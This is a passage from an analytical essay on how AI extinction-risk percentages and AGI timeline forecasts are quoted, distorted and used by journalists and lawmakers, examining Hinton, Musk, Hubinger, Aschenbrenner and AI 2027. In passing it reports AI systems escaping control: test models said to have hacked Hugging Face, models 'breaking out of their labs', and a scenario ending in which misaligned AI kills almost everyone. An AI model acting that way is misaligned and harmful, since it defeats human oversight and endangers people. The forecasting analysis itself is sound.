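None of these statistics is right for every purpose. The mean is the probability you would hold if you thought each respondent equally likely to be right and had no other information. A few people with very high numbers influence it heavily, and they may be the best informed or the least careful. The median limits their influence but ignores how worried they are. Averaging the log-odds of the five invented answers gives about 6 percent. This method fails on the real answers to the value question, as it did with the dates,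 because a quarter of the 2022 respondents said zero. A reader who gets the median, the mean and the share together can at least see that there are many low answers and a long tail of high ones.

### Percentages against "1 in X"

All of these statistics depend on people meaning 1 in 20 when they write "5%". An experiment by FRI, which asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI in different ways, gives some reason to doubt that they do. Grace and colleagues report that the answers were nearly six orders of magnitude apart, with much lower estimates from people who saw example odds for low-probability events. If one group's typical answer were 5 percent, a gap of six orders of magnitude would put the other's at 1 in 20 million, and a government might reasonably spend billions on the first risk but nothing on the second.

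Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about the cause. One thought that people who answer in percentages anchor on the range from 1 to 99, while odds remind them of lotteries and let them express a tiny chance. Another suspected that the examples of rare events caused the effect by acting as low anchors. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team.

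Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds. Within each format, one group would see examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and the other would see common ones, such as a coin landing tails. If the examples are responsible, people who see rare ones should give tiny estimates in both formats. If the format is responsible, people who answer in odds should give tiny estimates whichever examples they see.

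The FRI experiment supports anchoring only if the examples caused the gap, and it doesn't show that hearing an expert's "10 percent" changes anyone's estimate. It also tested college graduates rather than AI researchers. Grace and colleagues suggest that their respondents' expertise and quantitative training might reduce the effect. They add that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so further examples would probably not make them give radically lower ones. But those people all answered in percentages, so their answers can't show what they would have said in odds. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of its next respondents a "1 in X" box.

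## Spoken risk percentages from AI pioneers and company staff

AI Impacts' respondents answered a written question, but the percentages that politicians attribute to named people mostly come from interviews, podcasts and social media posts, where one person gives a number in a sentence or two. These cases are evidence about detachment, persistence and, to a limited extent, policy effect, but not about anchoring.

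### Similar percentages for different events

The best-known personal estimates mostly lie between 10 and 25 percent, but they cover different events and periods:

| Who and where | Figure | Event | Period | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, book, 2020 | 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 0.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, on what he would tell governments | "a 10% chance" | AI will "wipe out humanity" | 20 years | 0.5% |
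| Geoffrey Hinton, late 2024 | "10% to 20%" | Human extinction | 30 years | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| Elon Musk, Riyadh, October 2024 | "could be 10 to 20 percent" | AI "goes bad" | None given | |
| Elon Musk, Ted Cruz's podcast, March 2025 | "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 5 to 10 years | 1% to 4.4% |
| Dario Amodei, to Axios, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | |
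| Evan Hubinger, X, September 2026 | ">10%" | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 1% |

The last column spreads each figure evenly over its period. If the risk is p over T years and the same every year, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

A 10 percent risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1 percent. Over a century, the same 10 percent is equivalent to about 0.1 percent a year. The real risk is unlikely to be the same every year, so the column is useful only for comparing periods.

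Ord, a philosopher, published his 1 in 10 estimate in *The Precipice*. His definition of existential catastrophe includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their long-term potential, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower. He also warned that the estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, a range of roughly 3 to 30 percent that people who repeat "1 in 10" seldom mention.

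Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, has given several answers about the risk from AI. When a CBS interviewer asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he put it somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent" and called it "not inconceivable", according to the post *Geoffrey Hinton*. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superhuman AI, quotes the figure of 10 percent over 20 years that Hinton called a reasonable number to give governments, and also quotes him in April 2024 putting the "existential threat" at more than 50 percent. The two numbers could be consistent if the higher one was his own impression and the lower one allowed for colleagues who worry less.

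In late 2024, Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* treats this as an increase from his earlier 10 percent. If the earlier figure was his estimate for 20 years, the longer period could explain the whole change. At the same yearly risk, 10 percent over 20 years becomes 14.6 percent over 30, near the middle of his new range. Hinton also said AI was advancing much faster than expected, so he may have become more worried too.

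Hinton was still putting the risk at 10 to 20 percent in August 2026, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Two Axios articles published on the same day treated his estimate differently. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) included that remark, while *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave the 10 to 20 percent without the remark or the 30-year time frame.

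Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, didn't define "really, really badly". A devastating pandemic or a permanent dictatorship might qualify. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, added "our existence" in brackets to explain what would go badly, which makes Amodei's answer sound like an estimate of extinction. Scribner instead gives Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. A chart in Scribner's article puts the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent, which a hurried reader could mistake for another estimate of extinction.

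Some people who take the danger seriously refuse to give a percentage. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that treated extinction from AI as a priority comparable to nuclear war. She told Royle that the chance is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said "non-zero". Such answers are hard to include in a table of estimates, so an average of the published numbers leaves out people who decline to guess.

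### Hubinger's post and its retellings

Hubinger's figure spread as part of a larger story. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Axios put the number of views at over 110 million.

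In the reply where he gave his estimate of ">10% within the next decade", Hubinger also wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. The three researchers' posts each had a different time limit, and only Hubinger's included a percentage.

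Hubinger called the risk from current models low, but wrote that he was worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself. He said this was happening faster than expected, according to a Sky News report carried by Manx Radio. His estimate was therefore mainly about systems that didn't exist yet.

CBS News kept Hubinger's name, wording and deadline but didn't mention his view of current models, perhaps because he added that later. Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI kills everyone. The opening sentence of the CBS report gives a 10 percent chance that it "could", which taken literally is the chance that extinction is possible, though most readers probably understood it as he meant it.

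Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens by saying that three Anthropic researchers warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", though only Coxon had used that deadline. The article then quotes the key passages of all three posts, so anyone who reads a few more lines can correct the mistake. It later says that nobody is warning of an imminent high-level threat, which is close to Hubinger's point about current models.

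The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and says that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". The article itself correctly names Hubinger and says "within the next decade". The summary seems to combine Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline. The plural "researchers" also makes one man's personal estimate sound like a team's agreed finding.

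"This" decade and "the next" decade cover periods of very different lengths. The current decade ends at the end of 2030, about four years and four months after Hubinger's post, while ten years from the post ends in September 2036. If the risk is the same every year, 10 percent over ten years implies only about 4.4 percent by the end of 2030. A 10 percent risk by the end of 2030 would imply about 22 percent by September 2036. Hubinger's figure for 2030 might be below 4.4 percent, since he considers current models low risk, or well above it if he expects superintelligence soon.

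PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) included Hubinger's view that the current risk is low. Briefly's *Shut It Down* kept the percentage and the ten-year timeframe but called Hubinger a former Anthropic employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon.

These few reports, which aren't a fair sample, kept the number 10 more often than the deadline or the speaker's identity. In the *Los Angeles Times*, as in Chen's article, the error is in the text above the article, and the article itself has the correct version. This fits March and Simon's account of uncertainty absorption.

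### Cruz's retelling of Musk

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Senator Ted Cruz discussed Coxon's posts on the television programme *The View*. Cruz, a Texas Republican, oversees the Senate committee responsible for the Commerce Department, which employs the government's AI safety researchers. He recalled asking Musk on his podcast the previous year for "the odds that AI destroys humanity". International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* quotes Cruz as saying that Musk answered "10-20%".

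Elon Musk was asked in a podcast interview how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". The interview premiered on 17 March 2025, according to The Singju Post (2025), which published a transcript. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*, published that week, quotes his reply as "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent… in five to ten years". The transcript has only "maybe 10%" and ten years, but it seems to be missing some words. Musk goes on to say that the glass is "80 to 90% full", which fits a risk of 10 to 20 percent.

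After 18 months, Cruz correctly remembered Musk's range of 10% to 20%, but he left out the time limit of five to ten years and referred to AI in general instead of killer robots. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* included the time limit but misdated the podcast to January.

Musk may not have meant the range very precisely. Five months before the podcast, he told a conference in Riyadh that the chance of AI going bad "could be 10 to 20 percent". AI can go bad in many ways and at any time, so a bad outcome of any kind should be considerably more likely than killer robots annihilating humanity within ten years. Musk gave both the same probability, so he may have been using "10 to 20 percent" to mean "a serious risk".

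By the summer of 2026 Musk seemed reluctant to repeat the figure he had given Cruz. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded him of it and asked if he had changed his view. He said that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked whether he still thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance, he talked about the heat death of the universe. She also asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had those odds of blowing up, and he said that people could only try to minimise the probability of a bad outcome.

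In *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, Fong nevertheless told readers in Hong Kong that Musk had offered a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilation in that interview, although the number came from Minton Beddoes. This is close to persistence, because Fong presented an old figure as current after Musk had avoided repeating it, but the example is imperfect because Musk never clearly withdrew the figure. Cruz's version isn't persistence, because he said the conversation took place the previous year.

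Musk's estimate has also accompanied opposite arguments, one for winning the AI race and one for regulation, so the estimate by itself isn't enough to explain why someone chooses one over the other. In the 2025 podcast, one of the interviewers responded to it that America was in a race with China, and added, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese." The transcript doesn't show whether the speaker was Cruz or his co-host, Ben Ferguson. In September 2026, Cruz told the story while pointing to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

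### What lawmakers did after the warnings

Politicians reacted quickly to the posts by Coxon and Hubinger. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special House session on AI, and Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up", as The Indian Express reports. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham calling for a new multinational treaty on AI.

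Jones's letter is the clearest link between Hubinger's comments and a specific proposal, but it's weak evidence that the percentage mattered. Sky News reports that Jones cited the comments, without saying whether he relied on the 10 percent or on the fact that a senior Anthropic researcher feared extinction. The letter is also only a request for a treaty, not a government decision to negotiate one.

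Much of the American legislation was already under way:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, which CBS News says would give Congress the authority to switch off dangerous models, dates from July, after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.
- Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, also in July.
- Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill, and Thune had told Reuters in July that it would cover catastrophic risks.
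- Senator Bernie Sanders had asked AI companies in August to pause development.

California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors on 9 September, but state legislators must have passed it before the posts could have influenced them. Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing the kill switch bill. Even if the number was a joke, he had probably made up his mind before he saw the post.

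The posts could still have made these bills more likely to pass, but the effect of the percentage would be hard to separate from that of everything around it. Representative Lori Trahan justified action by pointing to researchers resigning, models breaking out of their labs and companies racing ahead, and she didn't mention a probability in the remarks that International Business Times Australia quotes. Coxon drew his enormous audience without giving one. Axios reports that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger supported it, but his percentage wasn't the only possible reason. He led alignment research at Anthropic, still worked there, and said that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. The reaction might have been much the same if he had written "a serious chance" instead of ">10%".

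President Donald Trump, the official with the most power over federal policy, publicly dismissed the warnings. On Thursday 10 September he told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and that he worried about failing to "win AI" against China. The same month, his administration urged other G20 members to regulate AI lightly. The figure may still have affected Congress.

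### New York asks for a number

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google about AI risks. Dugan reports in *The Wall Street Journal* that Speaker Julie Menin asked how each of them would "quantify the risk imposed by AI in the worst-case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know and didn't think it mattered whether the chance of something catastrophic was 1, 10 or 20 percent. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable," she said.

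Menin's question didn't define a catastrophe or set a time limit, so the council couldn't have compared the companies' answers even if they had given percentages. Dwyer's highest examples fall in the range that Hinton and Musk had made familiar, though she didn't endorse any of her examples.

Even a legislator who agrees with Dwyer might support an expensive rule to reduce a 20 percent risk but not a 1 percent risk. A rule that removed a quarter of the risk would prevent 5 percentage points of risk in the first case and 0.25 points in the second, for the same cost. Dwyer's answer also left open what a company should do while the risk remains unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the council that they supported guardrails such as third-party evaluators.

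Coxon also testified, and came closer to giving a probability than he had in September. He thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI", which implies a probability above 50 percent, and said that this could end in extinction. He gave no figure for extinction. If he thought that half of such cases would end in extinction, for example, his estimate for extinction by that route would be more than 25 percent.

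Headline writers can easily lose the distinction between catastrophe and extinction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presents this as support for a warning about extinction. Christiano also wrote that "most people could die" if humans lost control of superintelligence, but that is still short of extinction.

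The council was already considering bills on whistleblower protection and a city-run "kill switch" when Menin asked her question. She told the hearing that the idea of AI regulating itself "defies all reason", a view she had reached without a percentage from any of the companies.

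## The record of "AGI by 2027"

The date 2027 is better documented than most of the well-known risk percentages, which began as a sentence or two of speech. Two long documents made the case for it and set out their definitions, reasoning and doubts, so it's fairly easy to see what later writers left out. Comparing the originals with the retellings gives evidence about detachment and persistence, a little about policy effect, and none about anchoring.

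### Aschenbrenner's claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a 165-page series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, begins "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible." He means that AI models may be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by then. He expects robotics to take longer, and he thinks regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. His forecast could therefore prove right even if most workplaces look much the same at the end of 2027. AI Impacts' 2047 date is for a different event, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has to do every task, including physical ones.

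Aschenbrenner reached the date by counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, in "effective compute". This is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. He estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and compares the improvement in the models' abilities to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high school student. He expects another 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and therefore a similar jump in ability.

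That range implies a range of dates. Suppose AGI needs exactly 5 OOMs more than GPT-4 and growth is steady from the end of 2023:

| Growth over four years | When it reaches 5 OOMs |
|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | April 2027 |
| 5 OOMs | End of 2027 |
| 4 OOMs | End of 2028 |
| 3 OOMs | August 2030 |

The third row uses the pace of the trends he cites, half an OOM a year from computing power and half from algorithms. His best guess therefore assumes faster growth than those trends. The table leaves out "unhobbling", his term for changes that let models use abilities they already have, such as giving them tools or more time to work on a problem. Unhobbling could bring the date forward. The table also doesn't account for uncertainty about whether 5 OOMs would be enough.

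Aschenbrenner acknowledged that "the error bars are large" and that progress could stall if AI companies run out of training data. But in the same essay he wrote, "We are on course for AGI by 2027." He attached no probability to the date, so one reader might take his phrase "strikingly plausible" to mean 20 percent and another might take it to mean 70 percent.

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted the words "strikingly plausible" and said that none of this was set in stone. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* also kept the phrase, and mentioned that Aschenbrenner had launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, which gave him a financial interest in the subject. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), a critical article on the national security site Lawfare, dropped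 the phrase and said Aschenbrenner argues that AGI "will arrive". The sentence about being "on course" partly justifies Kannegieter's wording, so this is a mild case of detachment, and three articles are too few to show how common it was.

### Why the scenario was called AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In the story, AI systems take over programming in early 2027, speed up AI research, and become far more capable than any human around the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030 and one in which an AI company slows down in time and humans survive.

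Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when co-author Eli Lifland wrote the first draft of *AI 2027* in early 2024. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median at publication was 2031.

The authors kept the year anyway. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote at launch in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, his single most likely year, and that it would have been "annoying to change". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland agreed that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

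Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning roughly a 20 percent chance that AI would develop at least that quickly. He also referred to "our 3-5 year timeline", which, counted from April 2025, means 2028 to 2030 rather than 2027.

The year came from Kokotajlo's judgment in 2024, not from the forecasting model that the group published with the scenario. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought that AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that developers had barely begun training it on those. He also couldn't find a benchmark that seemed likely to remain unsolved after 2027. The group worked on the model later, mainly to explain its reasoning. The model's two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder". Lifland chose 2030 for the same milestone, partly because he thought the model might be wrong.

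He had good reason to be cautious. The model extrapolated AI's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. The authors gave a 45 percent weight to steady doubling, 45 percent to doublings that get faster and faster, and 10 percent to slower growth. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after

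d + dr + dr² + … = d/(1 − r) months

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last (r = 0.9), the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months, or five years. If each is 5 percent shorter, it takes ten years, and if each is 1 percent shorter, it takes 50. The first two cases would be hard to distinguish using early data. Lifland's models are more complicated than this, but he told AXRP that the shape of this curve is very hard to choose and that the choice can change the date a great deal.

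### The two forecasters' medians since 2018

AI Futures Project published the history of both men's AGI medians in January 2026. A dash means that it lists no figure for that date:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | – |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
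| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries for Kokotajlo are rough. The group inferred his 2070 median from the 30 percent probability he gave for 2040. The November 2020 entry comes from a remark about when the "point of no return" would happen, which may differ from the year AGI arrives. One of his later statements was about automating remote jobs. Some of the movement in his forecasts may therefore reflect changes in the question.

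Even so, the table suggests that the group didn't hold one date and then abandon it. Lifland brought his median forward by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, and had pushed it back by about three and a half years by January 2026. Part of the second change came from corrections to the timelines model. Lifland credits two critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with finding problems in it, although he rejected titotal's broader argument that such forecasts have little value.

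The most recent change was in the other direction, toward earlier dates. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, AI Futures Project (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The April post is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" in AI Futures Project's list of posts.

The group treats an automated coder and AGI as separate milestones. The first is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group defines AGI as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January, Kokotajlo's medians for the two were about a year apart, so a reporter who presented his mid-2028 date for an automated coder as his new AGI date would be misreporting the forecast.

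Subtracting one median from the other doesn't show how long he or Lifland expects the step between them to take, either. Lifland's medians of 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AGI are three years apart, yet his median for the time between the two events is only about 1.25 years. Three equally likely invented futures show how this can happen:

| Future | Automated coder | AGI | Years between |
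|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2028 | 2029 | 1 |
| Middle | 2032 | 2035 | 3 |
| Slow | 2040 | 2041 | 1 |
| Median of the column | 2032 | 2035 | 1 |

Lifland's interview also shows how old medians can stay in circulation without anyone misquoting them. The episode's introduction mentions *AI 2040*, a scenario the group released on 9 July 2026, so the episode came out after the April update. But Lifland gives the older medians, including Kokotajlo's median of 2029 for an automated coder. He did warn that their real timelines might already be shorter, but a listener who missed the warning would have come away with an out-of-date forecast.

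### What the newspapers got wrong

In late December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. They were right that his median had moved later, but in January AI Futures Project accused them of three substantial errors.

The group says *The Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* wrongly implied that the authors had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027. The authors say they emphasised their uncertainty several times in *AI 2027*, and that they "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year".

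*The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode with the new model's output at median parameter values. *The Washington Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

The same four newspapers also presented results based on Lifland's parameters as Kokotajlo's view. The group's website displayed Lifland's version by default, with a note saying so. Lifland thinks journalists assumed the results were Kokotajlo's because he is better known. A headline similarly attributed Hubinger's 10 percent figure to Coxon, whose resignation was the bigger story.

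These mistakes can make a modest revision look dramatic. The table below treats a bare year as the middle of that year, as the group does in its own graph:

| Comparison | 2025 figure | Early 2026 figure | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode, old and new | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median, old and new | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median, old and new | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
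| Kokotajlo's old mode, his new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old mode, Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |

Only the first three rows compare the same statistic from the same person. The last row compares different statistics from different people, and the resulting gap is more than twice the largest real change. None of the newspapers printed exactly this comparison, since they used model outputs rather than Lifland's median, but it shows how large the combined error can be.

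*Inc.*'s headline, "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", has a further problem that the group doesn't mention. It gives the year of a different event as the year humanity ends. In *AI 2027*, humanity dies in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks a misaligned AI, one with goals that conflict with ours, is less than 50 percent likely to kill everyone.

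The trade publication Capacity made a subtler mistake. Its article *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* describes 2027 as a "central estimate" and says that Kokotajlo and his collaborators now expect autonomous coding towards the early 2030s. That fits Lifland's 2032, but Kokotajlo's median was still late 2029. Capacity attributes its account of his change of mind to "reporting from multiple outlets". If those were the outlets with the errors, that would explain the date.

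The list of errors is good evidence of detachment, because the group knows best what it had forecast. But the list isn't a fair sample of the coverage, because the group chose articles it objected to and was defending its own reputation.

### Did the authors invite the mistake?

Readers had some reason to take 2027 as the group's central forecast. The year is in the title, and the scenario's own summary, which Manuel copied onto the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, describes the story as the authors' "best guess" about the effects of superhuman AI. Alexander explained on his blog that the year was really a fast case, but someone who had read only the scenario wouldn't have seen that explanation.

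Lifland accepts part of this criticism. He told AXRP that the name contributed more than the authors had expected to people focusing on the date, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median. The group has since added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

His defence is that a concrete story gives people something to disagree with. People who argue in the abstract that "X could happen" seldom work out what would follow, and readers find a story more urgent. The authors also wrote two endings, partly because they feared that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

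In a forecast, the authors could give a range of years, such as 2026 to 2040 for an automated coder, but in a story they had to choose a particular date. Lifland says they forced themselves to choose specific details even when each was unlikely. He recalls giving the goals they chose for their fictional AI a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Readers had to work out for themselves which details the authors considered likely, including the most prominent one, the year.

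Lifland also thinks the attention did some good, because many readers came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which was roughly the authors' message. This is an author's impression of his readers, and even if he's right, it doesn't show anchoring, because the long scenario's arguments may have persuaded them.

The scenario's title also complicates the question of persistence. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was already later than 2027, but his mode, the single most likely year, was still 2027, so the title reflected a current forecast. By early 2026 his mode had moved to 2028 or 2029, but anyone who mentions the scenario by name still repeats 2027.

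### Near-term dates in policy documents

In March 2025 Anthropic gave the US government a similar date, in response to a request for advice on the forthcoming AI Action Plan. Sarma and colleagues at RAND quote the company as predicting that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Five months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". The prediction sent to the government sounds considerably firmer, at least in the words RAND quotes.

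The White House published the plan in July 2025, but the order of events doesn't show that Anthropic's date affected it.

A forecast date can also move when it is given as a number of years from now, as Amodei's later remarks show. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. RAND says that he "reaffirmed" his timeline, but this range runs from January 2027 to January 2028, so the earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027. Phrases like "within two years" are easy to repeat but lose their meaning without the original date. RAND also mentions credible forecasters who expect AGI "within the next one to four years", which in early 2026 meant about 2027 to 2030. Somebody who copies that phrase into a briefing in 2028 will move the forecast to about 2029 to 2032.

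RAND is more careful with *AI 2027* itself. Sarma and colleagues call it a "scenario exercise" and use it as the most detailed public example of a school of thought that expects AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This avoids presenting the year in the title as a prediction, but it still hides the disagreement among the scenario's authors, because Lifland's median of January 2035 falls in the range RAND gives for a more cautious school. RAND does warn that individual experts may not fit neatly into its categories.

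RAND also cites the group's timelines forecast, among other sources, for a more specific claim. If the recent acceleration in AI's time horizon continues, AI agents could complete week-long projects as early as late 2026 or early 2027, which might allow AI to start automating AI research. Sarma and colleagues state that condition and also give a date in the late 2020s in case the slower, longer-run trend continues. A minister's aide who copied only the earlier date would leave out both the condition and the later date.

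*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a report on European policy, gives a range instead of a single year. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and says AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 "or even earlier". The range is harder to turn into a slogan but, like Aschenbrenner's claim, it calls the outcome plausible without giving a probability. The words "or even earlier" also leave it without a clear start. A government could read it as a reason to prepare now or as permission to wait until 2030.

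There is some evidence that beliefs about timing affect what people recommend. In 2024, RAND ran wargames about the arrival of AGI, and Sarma and colleagues report that participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This is more direct evidence of an effect on policy than any quotation in a report. But it shows only that lead time matters in general, and the recommendations made in the games were not binding.

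### Whether the date is right and whether people reported it correctly

It's too early to say whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and in April 2026 his group moved its coding forecasts earlier again. Neither update affects whether newspapers described his views correctly.

In the early 2026 interview, Lifland thought that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, in which lower is better:

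score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Compare the 20 percent forecast with a newspaper's version in which Kokotajlo is certain:

| Version of the forecast | Score if AGI arrives by the end of 2027 | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Certain | 0 | 1 |

If AGI arrives by 2027, the newspaper's version will score better than Kokotajlo's actual forecast, even though it misstated his view. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, people may say he was wrong about 2027, although he thought this outcome was more likely. A single outcome can't show whether 20 percent was a good estimate. Testing that would require collecting many of his forecasts at around 20 percent and checking whether about a fifth of them came true.

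Nobody can score Aschenbrenner's claim this way, because he never gave a probability. If 2028 begins without AGI, his critics can quote "on course for AGI by 2027", and he can answer that he only called that date "strikingly plausible".

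## Later AI forecasts that lean on earlier ones

A few years before *AI 2027*, the best-known forecasts of very powerful AI came from a handful of people and centred on 2050 or 2060. If those dates pulled other people's forecasts towards them, a policymaker would be wrong to count ten similar forecasts as ten independent opinions. The evidence comes mostly from forecasters' own accounts and one small survey, which can show that forecasters deferred to earlier forecasts but can't easily show that they anchored on them.

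### Biological anchors and Karnofsky's summary

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, posted a long draft on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Since nobody knew, she used comparisons from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, or that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Her central estimates ranged from about 10^28 to 10^41 operations. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90 percent of her weight across these comparisons and put 10 percent on the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce the requirement, and when falling prices and rising budgets would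 let somebody afford it.

The comparisons are the "biological anchors" of the report's title. Cotra chose and defended them as reference points, so the word does not refer to the bias that psychologists study. But one step of her method resembles anchoring and adjustment. For the rate of algorithmic progress, she took published estimates as "anchoring points" and deliberately moved away from them. According to her main source, the computation needed for an image-recognition task halved about every 16 months. She assumed a halving every two to three and a half years because she thought progress on transformative AI would be slower.

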